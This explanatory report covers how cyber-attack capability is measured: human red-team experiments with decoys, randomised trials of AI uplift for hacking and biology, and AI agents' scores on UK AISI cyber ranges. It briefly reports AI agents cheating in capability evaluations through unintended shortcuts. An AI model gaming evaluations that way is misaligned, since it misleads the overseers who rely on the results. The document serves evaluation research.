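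An insurer with records from thousands of companies could try to measure whether products with higher test scores lead to fewer breaches, but the product's effect would be hard to isolate. Companies that choose high-scoring products may also employ more security staff, who would reduce breaches regardless of the product. Recorded breaches are also a poor measure, because a company can report only the intrusions it knows about. A product that detected more intrusions could make its customers look less secure, unless the insurer counted only breaches that caused a loss.

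## What have experiments with human attackers on cyber ranges shown?

Experiments with human attackers have shown that defences can change where attackers spend their effort, and that people given the same network and time differ widely in how much they achieve. Their estimates of how much a defence hinders attackers are much less precise. Unlike scripted emulations, these experiments let participants choose their own targets and methods.

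### Students against a working system

In February 1993, researchers from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and City University in London let students attack a computer system at Chalmers while other people were using it. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the experiment, which the researchers believed was the first of its kind. Engineers could already estimate how long a machine would run before it failed, and the researchers wanted a similar measure of how long a system would withstand attack. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort, which would combine time, skill, experience and money, rather than calendar time, because a system that nobody attacks can last for years.

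The target was a set of 22 workstations that shared a file server. The researchers planted no weaknesses in it, and its administrator ran it more or less as usual. The attackers were students with a strong interest in computers, such as members of the university's computer club. They had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations, advantages that an outsider would lack.

Twenty-two students came to the briefing, and 13 submitted reports. In seven weeks those 13 reported 37 attacks and 25 breaches, nearly half of them in the first days. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students already knew or could carry out with existing software. All nine students who tried the most common method gained control of one workstation, and seven of them went on to take over the whole system.

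The totals mean little, however, because the students counted breaches differently. Some counted taking over a workstation and then the whole system as one breach, while others counted two. MITRE, by contrast, fixes its steps and substeps before the test. Some students also announced an attack and never reported how it ended. The system logged more than 73,000 of their commands, but automatic programs issued most of these, and other activity took place on computers the researchers could not monitor.

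### Three phases of an intrusion

After further experiments with students, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) proposed in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that an intrusion has three phases.

1. In the learning phase, attackers are still getting to know the system and rarely succeed. In a companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), the researchers put any early breach down to luck.
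2. In the standard attack phase, attackers work through known methods and succeed much more often.
3. In the innovative attack phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so their success rate falls again.

In the standard phase, the times between breaches roughly followed an exponential distribution, which engineers also use for the times between failures of a machine. If the average time to the next breach is m hours, the chance that an attacker goes t hours without one is

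P(T > t) = e^(−t/m).

If the average time to a breach is 4 hours, the chance of getting through an eight-hour day without one is e⁻², or about 14%. A defence that raised the average to 8 hours would increase this chance to about 37%. With this model, an analyst can use one measured average to forecast the chance of a breach in an attack of any length, and can compare two defences by how much effort each requires from an attacker.

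In *Modeling system integrity of a security critical system using Colored Petri Nets*, Houmb and Sallhammar (2005) suggest that a larger simulation could use the length of the learning phase as the delay before an attack begins and the length of the standard phase as the delay before it succeeds. They left a full worked example for later, so their paper doesn't show whether such a simulation predicts real breaches.

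The exponential model assumes that an attacker's chance of success in the next hour never changes, so one who has failed for ten hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started. This may be reasonable while there are plenty of known methods left to try, but it can't describe people who are still learning or have run out of ideas. The model also counts every breach equally, although Olovsson and colleagues had already noted that breaches differ enormously in their value to an attacker.

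Another problem is that an exponential model can describe each attacker perfectly and still be wrong for the whole group, because some attackers are faster than others. Suppose each attacker's time to breach follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 1 hour for half of them and 9 hours for the other half. The overall average is 5 hours, and an exponential model with that average predicts that 1.8% of attackers will still have no breach after 20 hours. The true figure is 5.4%, because nearly everyone left by then is from the slower half.

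The Chalmers researchers knew that skill would be hard to include in their measure of effort, so in the 1993 experiment they chose students of similar expertise. That made the students easier to compare, but less representative of attackers. *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) describes a student project that took people with no special knowledge of security and expected 40 to 80 hours of work from each. The outcome still depended heavily on the student. Some wrote new attack tools, while others only looked for existing ones.

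### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study tested decoys, which are fake computers placed on a network to mislead intruders, on professionals instead of students. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues (2019) believed it to be the largest study of its kind on professional red-teamers. Their design paper, *The Tularosa Study*, reports 132 participants. The main results are in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021), which reports 139 participants and analyses 123 of them.

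Each participant attacked a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. For half the participants, the network also had 50 decoys. The decoys looked almost like real computers in a network scan, but every attempt to break into one failed. The researchers also told half the participants, some with decoys and some without, that there might be deception on the network. This produced four groups, including a control group with no decoys and no warning.

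The participants played an espionage group that had already gained a foothold and wanted to learn as much as possible about the network. They worked alone for a day, with a standard set of attack tools and a separate laptop for looking things up online. The researchers didn't hide any flags because they feared flags would change people's motives or give the decoys away, and because they wanted participants to decide for themselves what was valuable.

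Without flags, the researchers had to piece together each person's progress from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings, chat messages and alerts from decoys. The table gives some of the results. An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to break into a computer, and the "known flaw" is one the researchers deliberately left open on several machines.

| Outcome | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
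|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attacks on real machines through the known flaw, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| People seen taking valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Valuable files taken | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |

People who faced decoys made less progress on all of these measures. They also aimed commands at fewer real machines, 23 on average against 32. Every one of them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine, so a defender watching the alerts would have been warned in time. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

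### How firm are the Tularosa results?

The evidence that decoys hinder attackers is fairly good because it is consistent across several kinds of record, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Thirteen of the 63 people without decoys took valuable files (21%), compared with 6 of the 60 people with decoys (10%). The 95% confidence interval for that 11-point difference runs from about −2 to +23 percentage points. The researchers' own test of the files taken gave p = .055, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance 5.5% of the time if decoys had no effect. That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, although the researchers describe the reduction as significant in their discussion.

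Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. The paper gives an average of 1.4 successful exploits for everyone who faced decoys, but the two groups that faced them averaged 2.3 and 1.9. Removing extreme values separately for each analysis might explain the mismatch. For the use of a stolen administrator account, the paper prints p = .0034 beside a test statistic that corresponds to about .034. The result would still pass the 5% threshold, but by a smaller margin.

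The researchers also tested many outcomes and generally left out the non-significant results for lack of space. If decoys did nothing, 20 independent tests would still have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The outcomes in this study weren't independent, since someone who breaks into fewer machines will usually take fewer files.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that decoys may work even better if attackers know about them. This is harder to accept because they treat both more and less contact with decoys as support for it. People who had been told about deception touched their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21 and aimed one common attack tool at twice as many decoys, which the researchers count as wasted effort. But only 11 of these people tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who hadn't been told, and the researchers count that as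 slower progress. Fewer login attempts could also mean that a warning helps attackers avoid decoys. The researchers reject this explanation because the warned group kept setting off alerts all day. The test would have been stronger if they had stated in advance which results would count against the idea.

Warning attackers about decoys that didn't exist had no statistically significant effect on their progress. Some still blamed their failures on the imaginary defences, and one reported that "This network was filled with deception". The researchers suspect that a false warning would work better on a real network, where there are more oddities to be suspicious of.

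### A fixed task

Some of the same researchers ran *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues), which asked computer specialists to steal particular data from a virtual network. The task required six techniques in a set order. For one group, the computers under attack returned false responses to some commands. Fewer people in that group completed the task, and those who did took longer.

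Success is much easier to judge with a fixed task than it was in Tularosa, but attackers have less to decide. The comparison of times probably understates the delay because it includes only people who finished.

### Large differences between people

In Tularosa, the differences within each group were large compared with the differences between groups. Nine of the 35 people in the control group took all of its 180 files, and the researchers found no sign that the others took any. In all four groups, the standard deviation of the amount of data participants sent over the network (how far individuals typically were from the average) was larger than the average. A few unusually active people could therefore shift a group's result.

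Part of the reason may be that "professional red-teamer" covers a wide range of experience. On average, participants had 4.3 years of experience in network penetration (standard deviation 3.9) and rated their own skill at it 2.9 out of 5. With about 30 people in each group, random assignment can still give one group more of the strongest attackers. The researchers limited the influence of a few very active people by removing extreme values and using statistical tests that compare ranks instead of averages. But the extreme values may matter most in an attack experiment, since one very capable intruder can do more damage than 30 average ones.

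### Learning from one day to the next

Testing the same person twice is one way to deal with individual differences, and the Tularosa participants attacked a second version of the network on another day. But by then they knew the tools and the kind of network better, and anyone who had been told about deception still knew about it.

Two of the four groups, neither of which was told anything about deception, help to separate the effect of practice from that of decoys. One group had decoys only on the second day, and the other had them only on the first. Suppose practice adds 2 successful break-ins on the second day and decoys remove 3. From the first day to the second, the group that gains decoys will make 1 fewer break-in, and the group that loses them will make 5 more. Half the sum of these changes gives the practice effect, (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, and half their difference gives the effect of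 decoys, (−1 − 5) / 2 = −3.

This works only if meeting decoys on the first day doesn't change how people behave on the second. But Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also wanted to know whether the effect of decoys lasts after they are removed, and the same two groups can't answer both questions. The results in the 2021 paper avoid the problem by comparing different people, which brings back the differences between individuals. In the 1993 experiment at Chalmers, the students attacked one system for weeks, so learning was part of what the researchers were studying.

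### Teams and shared sessions

Most of the Tularosa participants normally worked in groups of two or three, but the researchers had them work alone so that each person would count as a separate result. The Chalmers researchers also barred the attackers in their 1993 experiment from collaborating. Both choices produced more data points from the same number of people but made the experiments somewhat less realistic.

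Even people working alone may not give fully independent results. The Tularosa participants came in sessions of up to ten, and the researchers put everyone in a session into the same group where they could. Anything that affected a session, such as a technical fault, would then look like an effect of the decoys or the warning. One session of ten people started late, and the researchers had to discard it. The 123 people they analysed came from 15 sessions, but the published statistical tests treat each person as independent. The researchers did use the same proctors and a standard script to keep the sessions alike.

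Defence exercises let researchers watch whole teams attack and defend. Andersson, Granåsen and colleagues collected a large amount of data on attacks and countermeasures during Baltic Cyber Shield 2010, a multinational exercise with civilian and military participants, and reconstructed the events afterwards (*Exploratory Sequential Data Analysis of a Cyber Defence Exercise*, 2011). The exercise was not purely an experiment, since one of its aims was to learn how to run such exercises better.

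Records like these can show how an attack and the response to it unfold, which neither Tularosa nor Moonraker was designed to do. But in a live exercise the attackers may concentrate on whichever team looks weakest, and the defenders keep changing their networks, so researchers can't hold either side constant. Live exercises also yield few results for the number of people involved. If one team of ten attacks six defending teams of ten, seventy people take part but there are at most six outcomes to compare, all of which depend on the same attackers.

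### Progress is easier to record than skill

A computer can record what attackers do, but not how good their decisions are. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues used the number of keystrokes as a rough sign of progress and found that participants who faced no decoys typed more, about 10,600 keystrokes compared with 8,700 for those who did. They acknowledge that an efficient attacker may type less, and that some of the typing was note-taking. In an earlier pilot study, observers sat with participants and asked them to think aloud. This gave a better view of their reasoning but was impractical with the more than 130 people in the full study, who were supposed to explain their plans in a chat program instead. One sent 304 messages in a day, while 13% sent none.

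The Tularosa researchers also tested participants' reasoning, memory and personality. The red-teamers were more decisive than a comparison group of students, but their scores for abstract reasoning and working memory were not significantly different. These tests don't measure how well someone can break into a network. Hacking competitions don't provide that measure either, according to *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019), because their organisers rarely set out to measure human performance or psychology.

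### Volunteers are not criminals

People who agree to attack a network for researchers have different motives from criminals, and each study tried to compensate for this. At Chalmers, the researchers led students to believe that a points system would reward realistic behaviour, although they had not devised one. They also set no end date at first, in case a deadline changed how the students behaved. After about five weeks the students had almost stopped attacking, so the researchers announced a deadline. Only six students, the most productive ones, came to the final meeting, so the opinions gathered there came from an unusually keen group.

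Tularosa hired its participants through contractors and kept them at their desks for the day, which largely prevented this kind of dropout. But more than half of them said their usual jobs lasted a week or longer. The participants also faced no live defenders, and although the researchers hinted at the need for stealth by casting them as an espionage group, getting caught had no consequences.

Decoys could therefore affect real intruders more or less than they affected the study's participants. A criminal who suspects a trap may give up and look for an easier victim, which a participant who is there for the day can't do. A spy may spend weeks working out which machines are real.

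## How much has AI helped people attack in controlled trials?

Controlled trials with AI models from 2024 and 2025 found that novices who could use a chatbot did somewhat better at hacking tasks, but most of the trials were too small to rule out chance. The results also went out of date quickly. In 2026, a newer AI agent solved all the tasks from one of these trials.

### Meta's volunteers

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's model Llama 3 405B helped people hack. All 62 volunteers worked for Meta. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each spent an hour attacking a practice machine with search engines but no AI model, then an hour attacking a different machine of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed and how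 long each phase took.

| Change in the hour with Llama | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase | 9 min 12 s less | 1 min 44 s less |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of either challenge. One expert said the AI was as bad at these machines as the expert was.

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because everyone worked without the model first. The change from the first hour to the second therefore combines several effects:

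observed change = uplift + effect of order + difference between the machines.

Suppose novices completed 2 phases on average in the first hour, without Llama, and 2.44 in the second, with it, a rise of 22%. If practice alone added 0.3 phases and the machines were equally hard, Llama added only 0.14. But putting the Llama hour second could also have hidden some of its help. Wan and colleagues report that the second hour sometimes ran into people's scheduled meetings, and that some volunteers let the model finish long answers because they wanted observers to have the full text. If the lost time lowered the second-hour average by 0.3 phases and practice added nothing, Llama added 0.74.

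To solve this problem, Meta needed to have half the volunteers start with the model, so that practice would help both conditions equally. The Tularosa researchers did something similar with decoys, giving them to some people on the first day and to others on the second. Recruiting more volunteers would not have solved Meta's problem.

An Amazon study of plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks solves part of the problem by using separate groups. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), some non-experts planned with a model from the start and others planned without one. Comparing their first plans shows how much the model helps people create a plan, with no practice effect. Some of the second group returned on another day to revise their plans with the model. Nobody revised a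 plan without it, so any improvement that day could have come partly from having more time to think, which is the same weakness as in Meta's experiment.

### RAND's randomised trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a randomised trial of how much AI helps people hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack.

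On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants, but the estimates of uplift in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The 2025 chatbots were therefore not enough for most participants to finish those chains, but the results can't show whether one group came closer.

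AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This could matter outside the laboratory if it keeps would-be attackers from giving up early, but only if they can then complete the later stages.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed.

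The models' safeguards probably reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up messages. An attacker with an equally capable model without safeguards might have got more help.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial needs about 93 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 30% to 50%, with the usual standards. These are a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. If p₀ is the success rate without AI, p₁ the rate with it and p̄ their average, the number per group is

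n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. For a rise from 30% to 50%, p̄ is 40%, so

n = (1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678)² / 0.2² ≈ 93.

The number changes quickly with the size of the effect.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
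| 30% | 40% | 356 |
| 1% | 5% | 285 |

RAND's trial had about 78 people per group, somewhat short of 93, and its results for novices come from fewer people. Suppose half of the participants were novices, or about 39 per group, and 30% of those without AI completed the easiest chain. If AI really raised that rate by 18 points, the trial would have had only about a 37% chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, RAND would have needed about 115 novices per group. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave novices no help.

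### One novice and many competitors

A study of one person can show what is possible, but it can't measure average uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed an undergraduate who had never tried a capture-the-flag task. She used a harness called Cybersecurity AI, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. After practising on other challenges, she attempted five from an Austrian national competition. The researchers compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same competition.

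She solved four of the five challenges. One took her 4 hours, compared with an average of 7.7 for those surveyed. Another took her 7 hours, compared with an average of 1.8, partly because the AI couldn't use a debugging tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She gave up on the fifth after 10 hours and 20 attempts. On every challenge, she tried more approaches than the average competitor but spent less time on each approach.

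The study shows that somebody with her background could solve real competition tasks with the models of the time, and where the tools failed. It doesn't show how much of her success came from AI, because nobody knows what she would have solved without it. She was a novice at hacking but had about six years' experience running and engineering computer systems. She was also one of the two researchers, and had plenty of time to learn because the study lasted almost a year.

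Only 31% of the people she was compared with said they had no experience of using AI in their work, so they were not a group without AI either. They had volunteered for the survey and reported their own times, and only four of them answered for each of the two hardest challenges. Schachner and Wachter rightly ran no significance tests, since you can't estimate an average from one person.

Large competitions have the opposite problem, with many participants but no random assignment. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour contest in November 2025, in which 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, calls the data the most operationally realistic available for comparing AI-augmented teams with those that companies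 employ today. But teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to connect an AI agent to a hacking platform may have been more skilled to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI helped.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration* covers a smaller question that competitions can answer well, namely how people and AI divide the work.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an AI assistant its researchers built for a live contest, and analyses 2,299 chat messages to see who led at each point and what went wrong. Such records can help explain an uplift that a randomised trial has found, but they can't replace the trial.

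### What biology shows about proxy tasks

Two biology studies from 2026 show how much the choice of task can matter. Both tested novices with largely the same 2025 models. One found that AI helped a lot on computer tasks, while the other found no significant effect on completing laboratory work.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and coding problems. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. This figure appears to be a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), because its confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or roughly 3.5 times as high.

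Only 47 of the participants were in a randomised comparison, and they did the coding problems. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI, and they supplied the results for six of the eight sets of tasks. The benefit on those six sets is large, but it was measured in only ten people.

AI did not help on a long virology problem, where the group without it scored 58% and the group with it 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. Model refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected this problem, but the explanation about the paper is plausible because having it helped the comparison group do better without AI.

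*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The trial had too few successes to measure the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Other results suggested some benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a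 typical task by a factor of about 1.4. That estimate is also uncertain, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Laboratory work needs skills that text may not teach well. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences or materials, and novices may not have been able to spot these errors. But the two studies differed in participants, time limits and scoring as well as tasks, so hands-on work may not be the reason their results differed.

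A proxy task can exaggerate AI's effect on a whole attack even when the measurement is accurate. Suppose an attack has three stages, which novices pass 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. They complete 40% × 50% × 10% = 2% of attacks. If AI doubles success at the first stage to 80% and changes nothing else, they complete 4%. The uplift is 40 percentage points on the first stage but only 2 points on the whole attack. Researchers could detect the 40-point uplift with about 23 people per group, but would need more than 1,100 per group to detect the 2-point uplift.

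Hacking differs from laboratory biology because an AI agent can operate a computer itself, so the attacker's manual skill matters less. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore no reason to expect little uplift in hacking. But in hacking too, help with a question or an early stage may not be enough to complete an attack, as RAND also found with the 2025 chatbots it tested.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, because easier tasks leave little room for AI to improve results. In its pilot study of ten people, 3 of the 5 with AI and 1 of the 5 without it succeeded on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were 4 and 3. Chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large about half the time.

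The risk in this advice is that a task can be so hard that people with AI fail too, as in Hong and colleagues' trial and RAND's harder chains. As a partial remedy, Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the task into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. In a hacking trial, the testers could give people who failed to break into the first machine an account on it, so they could try the next stage. This would show which stages AI helps with, but the testers would have to report separately how many people completed the whole attack without the testers' help.

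### What the guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines based on five principles: construct validity, external validity, internal validity (whether AI access caused the difference), sound statistics, and enough openness for others to check the work.

Researchers should register their plan before collecting data, use the same version of the model throughout, and watch for people in the comparison group who use AI anyway. If participants work in teams or classes where they might share AI's answers, the researchers should assign each whole team or class to one condition. They should also choose in advance any subgroups they want to compare, such as novices and experts, and recruit enough people for those comparisons. They should report the size of each effect with a confidence interval, share their data and code, and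 have someone independent check them.

The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.5%, instead of 5%, for new claims about AI's effects. At 80% power, detecting a rise from 30% to 50% then takes about 159 participants per group instead of 93. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes trials slower and more expensive. A safety evaluator may reasonably prefer the 5% level, because missing a real increase in danger could do more harm than a false alarm.

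The guidelines also include a template for stating a result that covers who took part, what AI access they had, how much it changed the outcome, compared with what, and over what period. Meta's experiment doesn't fit this template, because nobody was randomly assigned to work with or without Llama. Hong and colleagues' trial comes much closer. They registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to occasional AI use, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

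Nobody has yet tested whether following all the guidelines together improves AI research, as the paper acknowledges. Most of the individual practices come from fields such as medicine and psychology, where they have a longer track record.

### Trials that go out of date

Hong and colleagues added new models during their trial. They added OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. This kept the trial from testing only models that were already being replaced, but it made the result less clear, because the result doesn't describe any one set of models.

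RAND's trial went out of date even faster. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its models run commands on a computer, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The 2025 participants had up to eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they intervened only to get around programs that had stopped responding. The new findings describe AI as of April 2026, a month before RAND published the original trial.

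The retest had no novices and no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift directly. But the prompts were so simple that novices could probably do what the researchers did. If so, uplift on the harder chains has risen from almost nothing to nearly 100 percentage points. Part of the change may come from the harness rather than the models, since the trial participants had used AI as chatbots. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would help to separate the two effects.

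Retesting old tasks like this is an easy way to check whether a trial's conclusions still hold. But one model used progress that a different model had left on a target, so testers need to restore every machine between runs. Otherwise, a later model will look better than it is.

Evaluators can also shorten the delay by preparing the tasks, getting ethical approval and lining up participants before a model comes out. In a longer trial, they could add a new group for each important model and keep recruiting people to the group without AI. They should compare each new group with people recruited to the group without AI at the same time, because search engines and other ordinary tools change too.

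None of this helps if the tasks have become too easy. Sperisen and colleagues argue that capture-the-flag challenges may be close to that point, and that future tests will probably need defenders who detect and respond to attacks. Such tests cost more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

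## What do AI agents' scores on cyber ranges measure?

An AI agent's score on a cyber range measures how far one combination of model, harness and computing budget gets by itself on one network. Uplift is a different measure, which compares people with and without the model, but the score helps to explain uplift because a person who can run the agent can use whatever it achieves. In early 2026, the best agents completed about half of a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. By December, two models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run.

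### How testers run and score an agent

Testers give the model a goal and use a harness to connect it to an attacking machine on the range. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or its limit on time or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The testers then restore the network and start again, because one run doesn't reliably predict the next. Liu and colleagues found that the same system's results on AgentCyberRange varied a great deal between runs.

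If a range's builders plant an attack path, they can divide it into steps, much as MITRE divides an emulation plan. The agent's score is the number of steps it completes. Without a planted path, testers can record only whether the agent reached the goal or a general stage, such as control of a second machine.

Testers also need evidence that the agent did what it reported, so the consulting firm Booz Allen checks network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors. Even a real success may come from a shortcut the testers didn't mean to allow. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

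### The 32-step corporate attack

AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four connected networks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The agent starts with no login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and finally reach a protected database. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

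AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps.

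A larger budget also helped. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no extra skill to get this gain. The relationship was roughly

steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens),

where a and b depend on the model. AISI later reported an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens, which makes b about 6. The first 10 million tokens therefore bought almost one step per million, while the next 90 million bought about one step per 15 million. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since the attack has only 32 steps, but the researchers saw no sign of a plateau within the budgets they tested. A score without its token budget therefore means little.

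The steps also differ in how long they would take a human expert. The best run in this comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. Measuring progress in hours is not obviously better, because AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

### Average steps and complete attacks

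In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

Models that perform very differently can have the same average of 22 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs and averaged about 18 in the other seven. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average but would never reach the database. A company that wants to protect the database should care most about complete attacks. The average is more useful to a researcher following progress, because it can rise long before any model completes the attack.

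Ten runs are too few to rank models by how often they complete the whole attack. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% with three successes in ten runs, and about 3% to 56% with two. These results don't show that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at this task.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Tech Jacks Solutions has since described an unconfirmed result in which a model completed Cooling Tower and succeeded in 60% of attempts on the corporate range.

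Both ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy, a range without a planted path

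AISI built Zero Energy to test agents on a better protected network. The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network has separate areas for corporate work, management and research, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. It also has endpoint protection, and its internal traffic is signed or encrypted.

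The builders did not plant a route to the goal. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and use an attack path by itself. Each agent started with a network connection but no login details. The testers told it only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
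|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models are OpenAI's. GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate starts at about 74%. The time in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is far below the median and may refer to the fastest run.

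Failure is harder to interpret without a planted attack path. If every model had failed, AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. The two Astra models found a way in, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about that model. The successes are also more informative than completing a scripted attack would be. According to the technical report, as quoted by Zorz, the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

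### What Zero Energy left out

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection when the agents attacked it, but no security team or AI system to respond to alerts. A well-staffed company would have a long time to notice an intruder who needs 15 or 42 hours. The extra time would have made little difference at the organisation that detected nothing in CISA's red-team exercises.

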